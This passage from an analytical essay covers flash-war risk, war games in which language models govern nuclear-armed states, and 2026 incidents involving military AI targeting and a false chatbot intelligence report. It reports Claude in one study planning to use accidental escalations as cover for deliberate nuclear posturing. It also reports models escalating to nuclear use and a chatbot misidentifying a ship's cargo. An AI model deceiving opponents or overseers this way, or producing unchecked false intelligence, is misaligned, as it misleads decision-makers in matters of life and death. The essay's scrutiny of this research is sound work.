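Paul Scharre has done the most to apply the lesson of the 2010 crash to war. In "A Million Mistakes a Second" (*Foreign Policy*, 2018), he argues that militaries are building ever faster autonomous weapons, that accidents could make conflicts spiral out of control, and that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash.

Scharre's argument depends largely on competition. Most American officers want a person to approve the use of force. But if an enemy's machines react faster, a force that waits for approval may lose, even when the enemy's decisions are worse. He told 80,000 Hours that militaries could end up in an arms race in speed that none of them wanted, much as trading firms did. He imagines thousands of drones on each side of a front, reacting to each other while people watch like coaches on the sidelines. Commanders could change the general instructions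 but could not intervene in any particular exchange. He thinks this may be several decades away.

He thinks testing cannot remove the danger, because a military can test its own systems but not how they will interact with an enemy's. He doubts that a machine would have understood the stakes as Petrov did, and a machine might likewise fail to follow a vague order that a soldier could, such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war". Markets also have an authority that can stop trading, whereas he sees no good way for two armies to pause the fighting.

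The argument about competition seems sound when a fraction of a second decides who survives. The claim that fast local exchanges could grow into a war is much less certain and relies heavily on the comparison with the 2010 crash.

### How far the comparison holds

On the official account, the crash was triggered by a very large sale that people had ordered, and trading algorithms passed the selling on and probably made it worse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which wants circuit breakers for military AI, instead writes that interacting trading algorithms "triggered a market collapse". The two booksellers are a better example of a spiral with no outside trigger. The crash supports the more modest claim that a network of fast systems can turn one large shock into general disorder before anyone understands what is happening. In a military crisis, the shock might be an accident such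 as the loss of a patrol aircraft.

Armed forces also run out of ammunition. Traders can pass the same contract back and forth indefinitely, but a battery can fire each missile only once and then has to reload. In the example with factors of 1.1 and 1.2, a first salvo of five missiles would lead to one of more than 20,000 after thirty rounds, which no country could launch. The exchange would have to stop or take another form long before that. This is a strong reason to doubt that automated forces could fight a whole war at the speed of a market. But it doesn't rule out serious harm in the opening rounds, because five or ten missiles can kill a great many people.

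Missiles and aircraft also take time to arrive, but an automated system can respond before they do. In the border example, East's battery fired as soon as its computer had calculated where the interceptor came from. Flight time therefore delays the damage more than it delays the decisions, unless the systems wait until something has hit.

Automating a decision makes a response much faster only when the decision takes up a large share of the response time. Suppose that a brigade needs six hours to reach the border and its commander needs one hour to decide. If a computer decides in a second, the response still takes six hours, which leaves plenty of time to call the brigade back. But if a missile battery needs five seconds to launch and its officer needs a minute to decide, automation would cut the response from 65 seconds to about five. A flash war is therefore most plausible in short-range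 air defence, electronic jamming and attacks on computer networks, and least plausible where armies have to travel over land.

A more serious difference is that two hostile states have nothing like an exchange that can halt both. Every E-mini trade passes through one exchange, so the Chicago safeguard could stop all the traders at once, and none of them lost anything to a rival by waiting. Even in 2010, the Chicago pause did not stop trading in Accenture shares.

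But the feedback rule suggests that a referee is not strictly necessary. If West stops responding, its factor is zero, and the exchange ends however strongly East would have answered. In the same way, profnath ended the price spiral without asking bordeebook. But West may be under a real attack, and if it pauses then, it will take the next blow. A military pause has to deal with that problem, which the Chicago exchange never faced. Rivals could make it somewhat easier by agreeing in advance how their machines should behave. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement between rival states, similar to the American-Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea. It could not stop an exchange in progress, but it might give both sides more reason to believe that the other had made a mistake.

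Markets also recover more easily. Anyone who believed that Accenture shares were worth about $40 could profit by buying them for a cent, so buyers pushed the price back up. The exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Nobody can cancel a missile strike after it lands, and nobody in a crisis earns a quick profit by restoring peace. But governments have strong reasons to avoid war, and they often respond to an attack with less force than they suffered. Erik Lin-Greenberg's point that few wars begin without political approval suggests that they would have a chance to act on those reasons.

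No flash war is known to have happened, but this is only weak evidence that one never will, because the conditions for it have hardly existed. Scharre notes that automated air defences date back to at least the 1980s but that forces have rarely used them in their automatic modes, and two such forces have seldom faced each other. The evidence about flash wars comes mostly from simulated crises and from analogies like the 2010 crash.

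The differences between markets and armies make a short burst of unintended fighting much more likely than a full war at machine speed. The burst might end within seconds, when the launchers were empty or an officer switched them off. The leaders of both countries would then have casualties to explain and very little idea of why the shooting had started. Even deciding at human speed, they could conclude, as Iran did in 1988, that the other side had attacked on purpose.

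## War games with automated forces and language models

Real crises between automated forces are too rare to study, so researchers simulate them in war games. Players receive a scenario, take the roles of commanders or political leaders and decide what to do, while the organisers record their decisions and discussions. In some recent games the players are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies.

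As Lin-Greenberg (2022) explains in *Wargame of Drones*, a war game can show that an action is plausible, and the players' discussion can show why they chose it, but the game cannot predict a real crisis. The low stakes and short timetable may also make players bolder than they would be in office. A single game provides almost no evidence of how often an event would happen. If the event occurs in the only game played, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 2.5 to 100 percent.

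### RAND's game with "thinking machines"

RAND reported on a game of this kind in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of conventional crises. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to give them. They used these settings to signal resolve, much as Schelling's driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

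RAND attributes this escalation to the machines' speed and does not mention a fault. The players' signalling probably contributed too. A commander who tries to look determined by giving a system more freedom also leaves less time to notice a misunderstanding.

The game shows how such an escalation could happen, but RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games. The result also depends on what the designers assumed about weapons that mostly do not exist yet.

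RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who worked on the study, describes how this might happen. One side scales back its attacks to make room for talks. The other side's autonomous weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, treat the lull as an opening and attack harder. The weapons would be working as intended, and the side that had shown restraint would suffer for it. Laird argues that this could happen but does not report it happening in the game.

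Other games have produced less alarming conclusions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between two states is unlikely to change how risky escalation looks to them. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about collisions between Chinese and American uncrewed vehicles. The experts who played it thought that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them.

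### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg's own games suggest that uncrewed aircraft can help keep a crisis under control. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and each team had half an hour to plan a response for a senior commander. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

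None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, this split would have occurred by chance once in 35 times. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later drones and a show of force.

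The games could not separate the effect of the crew's deaths from the effect of losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

Two real incidents fit the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

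These findings are consistent with RAND's. Lin-Greenberg's players had time to talk and lost a remotely piloted drone, while RAND's players faced machines that acted faster than they did. Uncrewed aircraft may therefore make a crisis safer if they are shot down, but more dangerous if they fire.

The main objection to Lin-Greenberg's optimism is moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else, or nobody, will suffer the consequences. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites a drone that Iran sent from Syria into Israeli airspace in February 2018, and argues that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft on such a flight. That is plausible, though it is an inference about Iran's motives. Israel shot the drone down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and military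 positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in. These events also partly support Lin-Greenberg, because Israel widened its attacks after losing a crewed jet.

Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this objection. In another game, he found that people may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. He now describes both an "escalation control effect" and a "moral hazard effect" in *The Remote Revolution*, according to Vercesi (2026). MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that drones have made military action more common but often have not led to major retaliation.

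If an incident involving a drone is a third as likely to lead to strikes, drones will still cause more strikes overall once they make incidents more than three times as common. The games measured the response to each incident but not how often incidents would occur.

### Five language models in charge of countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which five language models governed imaginary countries. The US military had already begun testing language models for planning by then. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy wrote out its private reasoning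 and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by sorting the actions by severity and scoring each country on those it took. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the scores ranged from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and that Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times.

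All five models escalated in some way, and most did so even when the simulation began without an incident. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The simulated countries built up arms in response to one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but Rivera and colleagues report it separately because it does not represent the models that companies normally release.

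The scale makes the scores hard to interpret on their own. One nuclear attack adds as much to the score as 30 peace moves subtract, so a nuclear-armed country choosing among the 27 actions at random would have a positive average score even if the other 26 were all peaceful. Comparisons between models, or between the start and end of a simulation, are therefore more informative than a positive score alone.

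Malfunctions are also harder to identify in a language model than in a Patriot battery. Investigators could compare the battery's output with its written criteria, but a language model has no such rule for the right response to an invasion. The best available test is whether its choices followed from its instructions. Rivera and colleagues gave each country goals and a history, and described some countries as wanting to change the world order. A model that attacked on behalf of such a country chose a permitted action to pursue an assigned goal, so the attack was hardly a malfunction, even if it was a terrible choice.

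Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts, the written instructions to the models, probably affected the results. They do not treat the findings as a forecast of how such systems would behave in general. The five models are also now several generations old.

### Models compared with human experts

A high escalation rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They ran 80 simulated games for each set-up, with one model writing a whole team's discussion and decisions.

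In the game, an American carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used it and that it had not performed as intended and had caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and they had to plan what to do next.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This does not prove that the models and people behaved alike on those actions. Some of the differences they did find were towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

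Adding a ranked list of priorities to the president's instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese boats. The list put protecting American personnel first, limiting damage to the ships second, and avoiding escalation of the crisis third. The model may have followed this ranking and put protecting personnel ahead of avoiding escalation. If so, the list made escalation more likely even though it included avoiding escalation as a goal.

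The models did fail to follow instructions about the players' personalities. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This is a bigger concern than the models' average aggression for people who want to use them to rehearse a debate among advisers, because an adviser who disagrees may prevent a mistake.

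### Cheap ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less prone to escalation without retraining it. They repeated the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, starting without an incident, and used Mistral-7B, a small, free model with little safety training. They expected escalation to be hard to reduce in such a model.

The researchers varied the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. One version of the prompt added a short summary of research on escalation. Another told the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking others. A third told it to write down, before acting, how it could de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

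| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research added | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries used nuclear weapons about six times in ten runs with the original prompt and never with the de-escalation prompt. All the versions still led to some escalation. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the average score had reached 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 for the original.

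Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that earlier results reflected careless set-ups as well as the models. It is less convincing as evidence of safety, because they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

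If fewer than 50 added words can more than halve the escalation score, other words might raise it, and the person writing a request in a crisis may not know which words matter. The choice of model also matters. Elbaum and Panter describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

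### Payne's nuclear crises

The most widely reported experiment used much more capable models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a score, up to a maximum of 1,000, but the models saw only its description.

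Payne also built in accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
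| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Each model appears only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 percent is a single case. Payne's main results give 95 percent, the figure that reached the headlines, as the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives it as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, because a game counts towards the second figure even if only one side used the weapons.

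GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although it looks the most dangerous in the table row for that outcome. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. By the usual definition these were accidental escalations, but the model had already escalated so far that a small further increase was enough. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

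In several games Claude also planned to exploit its own accidents, writing in one that the accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". The other player saw only the action and could not tell whether it was deliberate. Iran was in the same position after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when it faced a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost every game against the other models. Its typical peak on the scale was 175, a little above the threshold for nuclear signalling, compared with 900 under a deadline. It would have appeared safe in a test that used only open-ended crises. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

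None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When they pulled back, they only reduced the violence. Nuclear threats usually did not make them retreat. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

Probably none of this behavior was a malfunction. Each game had a winner, and most ended in outright victory. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was described in its brief as unpredictable. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the open-ended games and lost all of them. Treating the crisis as a contest to win was correct within the game, but a government would still be foolish to take advice from models that did so.

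### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Panda and Reddie find the results unsurprising, given the text language models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn from the threats but not from the private doubts. The explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is hard to know what a model learns from its training.

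A newer experiment suggests that the rules of the game affect whether AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

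League and Dawson suspect that explicit goals cause the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

Payne's figures suggest that escalation depends on the model as well as the rules. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 and Claude at about 850, although both had the same menu and could win in the same ways. The same model also behaved very differently across types of scenario, so a statement such as "AI escalates" is too broad to be useful.

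### Drama, stakes and menus

A fair criticism of these experiments is that their prompts invite drama. A scenario about a declining power, a hostile rival and a last chance resembles the opening of a thriller, and language models are good at continuing a story in the expected way. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Running such a model a thousand times would measure this tendency precisely but would not show whether it predicts anything else.

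The stakes are also imaginary. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the models still had nothing to lose. Human players have the same problem to a lesser degree. They know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. This is a reason to compare models with people in the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did, rather than with perfect caution. Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

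Menus also limit players to the options the designer thought of. Lin-Greenberg let the teams in his games write their own plans partly for this reason. The models in Payne's games never chose any of eight peaceful options, so a lack of such options cannot explain the results. But those options were concessions, and a menu may leave out a compromise that both sides could present as a success.

These objections are good reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts. They are less reassuring about real use, because real requests also contain goals, deadlines and lists of options. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia, a request that already assumes Russia needs deterring. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials may come to approve such advice with little thought, so that in practice the model's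 output would determine the decision.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. If the goal matters most, the people who write the requests will need as much attention as those who train the models.

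## The 2026 Iran war: the Minab school and the Chinese ship

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces reportedly used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in the software that helped them choose targets. That morning, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. In the spring, American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had made a mistake about its cargo. The US government has said little publicly about Minab and did not answer reporters' questions about the ship, so much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

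### The strike on Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. According to the news agency AP (2026), it was in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to the base.

The most detailed account of the strike is Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), an entry in a database of civilian deaths. School staff had heard about the war and were sending the children home, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect them before the first missile hit between 11:16 and 11:20. An injured teacher recalled a second missile within a minute, and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three.

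Estimates of the death toll have moved closer together over time:

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, before April | 168 | |
| Michigan Public (2026), March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October update | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's total also includes 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. Airwars identified all 157 people by name, though its entry still contains an older minimum of 152. Iran's downward revision makes its figure more believable, because a government trying to inflate the toll would probably not have lowered it.

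American leaders gave conflicting public accounts of who was responsible. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike "was done by Iran" (The Intercept, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that the United States never targets civilians (AP, 2026). By June the official position was that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Guard base. A person briefed on the preliminary US assessment was more direct, telling CBS News that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not meant to hit a school, and may have relied on old intelligence that still showed the site as military.

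In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, quotes the main findings.

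The mission's account and the American assessment agree on the main facts. In both, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, and the planners had failed to establish that it was a school. The accounts differ over blame. The mission called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's. But the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it is hard to dismiss as Iran's advocate.

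The US military opened a formal investigation in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes growing impatience in Congress by July. That month CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigation's findings were still secret in mid-September.

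### From a stored record to a target

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to make software recognise objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built, now brings images, sensor reports and stored intelligence together so that military staff can search them and prepare strikes in one place. In outline, a fixed target such as a building goes through four steps:

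1. An intelligence agency keeps a record of the site, with its location and purpose.
2. Software or a person picks out sites that suit the campaign and produces coordinates for them.
3. Staff review each proposed target and match it to a weapon.
4. A commander approves the strike, and a ship or aircraft carries it out.

The software can detect a mistake in the record only if it also has access to something that contradicts it.

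It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude proposed the school. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If the software generated only hundreds, many of the first day's targets, possibly including the school, may have come from elsewhere.

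Maven can also contribute to harm when its information is current. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

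If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was in it. The commander seems to have treated a vehicle near the raid as a threat, much as West's battery in the border example treated a silent drone as one.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The building was reviewed several times, but its record was not updated. The Decoder takes this account from a Los Angeles Times report on leaked investigation findings, which the Pentagon has not published.

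The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The Minab record was therefore probably not unusual, and records for other buildings may have been equally misleading.

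The New York Times reported that planners had used seven-year-old imagery. An image from about 2019 should have shown the wall, which had gone up at least three years earlier, so the image's age explains less than it seems to. The label was older than the image, and the reviewers apparently kept it. The wall was a good reason to check what the building was for, though it didn't prove that the building was a school.

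Commanders may also have had a more direct warning. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a July CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, though here it was relaying an American report. If the report is correct, the military's own system had flagged a weakness in its data, a kind of warning that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have.

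A record flagged as old may still be correct, however. If half the records on a target list carry the same warning, it does little to help commanders identify the one for a school. They could have acted on the warnings only by rechecking many targets or by not striking them until someone had. That would have been slow, but the alternative was to fire at buildings whose use nobody had recently confirmed.

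American procedure includes an optional check for this problem, called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

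Vetting would have helped only if the reviewers had consulted a new source. The earlier reviews of the building may have failed because they all relied on the same old record.

### How much time was there?

The planners of the strike on Minab had far more time than the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery, because their side chose when to start the war and the building could not move.

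If a careful check of one target takes an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a week. That is a large job, but a country planning a war could manage it. Planners could also have started by checking buildings near the edge of a base, or postponed strikes on doubtful targets for a few days. Postponing makes a strike on a barracks less effective, because the soldiers will leave once the war starts, but it matters less when the building itself is valuable.

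The shortage of people was probably more serious than the shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Michigan Public reported that Hegseth had also sharply reduced a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

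A live view of the site that morning might have prevented the strike without any change to the database. The injured teacher was standing in the schoolyard with a group of preschoolers when the first missile hit.

### People, data or AI?

Many people suspected soon after the strike that AI had played a role. Reports that Claude was being used in the war had appeared around the same time as a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute made Claude easy to suspect, but it provided no evidence about the Minab strike.

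Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Wes Bryant, a Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. In Newswav's *Bombing of girls’ school in Iran that killed more than 150*, Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said AI might have been involved, but a human analyst could easily have made the same mistake.

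The evidence so far supports the explanation that people and old data were at fault. The wrong label, the unread note and the disconnected databases all existed years before Claude. If Claude did propose the school, it may only have repeated what was in the record. In that case its output was technically correct, and a better model with the same data might have proposed the same building.

Automation could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A staff that prepares 100 targets a day will choose such a building about once every five days, while a staff that uses software to prepare 1,000 a day will choose about two a day, even if the software adds no errors. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war and that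 oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded.

Faster preparation can give staff more time to check targets, as defenders of automation can argue, but commanders can also use that time to attack more targets. The scale of the first day suggests that they used at least some of it this way. Military Times reports that the question "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" became central to the inquiries into Minab. The answer is still not public.

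Shabibi argues that no evidence shows Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. Civilian deaths rose after the military introduced it, but Maven may not have caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes also changed. The lack of evidence still weakens advocates' claim that the system has saved civilian lives.

Some targeting experts want to connect the databases and use more AI to find mistakes. Software could compare the target list with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. The check would be fairly independent because the people who label public maps do not normally work from American military records. It might have caught the mistake at Minab if the map showed the school.

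However, public maps may be unreliable around Iranian bases, and a government that knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. The false label would make an attacker hesitate to strike a real military target, which is a less serious mistake than bombing children.

After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step in this direction. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB and MARS, did not directly address their flaws but pointed to its analysts' thorough work. A more capable model would not by itself fix the problem that investigators reportedly found, because the next analyst's note would still not reach the model unless someone connected the databases.

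### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's four unnamed sources said.

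An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The military sent up aircraft, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

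The evidence for this incident is thinner than the evidence for Minab. Many outlets repeated the story, but their accounts all depend on CNN's, so they do not independently confirm it. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command had not responded to a request for comment when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

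Unlike the Patriot classifications, the chatbot's answer was false. The chatbot may still have been working normally, because language models can write false statements as fluently as true ones. The manifest is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link or drew a bad conclusion from an ambiguous entry. Many parts that a nuclear programme needs, such as pumps and valves, also have ordinary industrial uses.

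The second use of AI may have been more dangerous than the first, even though it did what the analyst asked. When officers see an intelligence report in the standard format, they reasonably assume that a trained person has weighed the sources. Software can now produce such a report without anyone weighing them. Officers would probably have asked where a pasted chatbot answer came from before sending up aircraft, but the finished report gave them much less reason to ask.

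Running the text through AI a second time also did not check the claim. The second request started from the first answer, so the AI could word and organise the mistake more clearly but was unlikely to correct it.

Mixing public and secret information also creates a risk that readers will assume a claim comes from intercepted communications when it comes from a website. An enemy who knew that analysts worked this way could publish false information for their chatbots to find. There is no sign that anyone did so in this case.

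In January, Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon's principles already require its AI systems to be traceable, but CNN found that organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. A simple improvement would be to mark every claim in a report that came from a language model and link it to the original intelligence. The officers receiving the report would then have known which claim to check, and could probably have checked it in less time than it took to prepare a boarding party.

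### Would a boarding have started a war?

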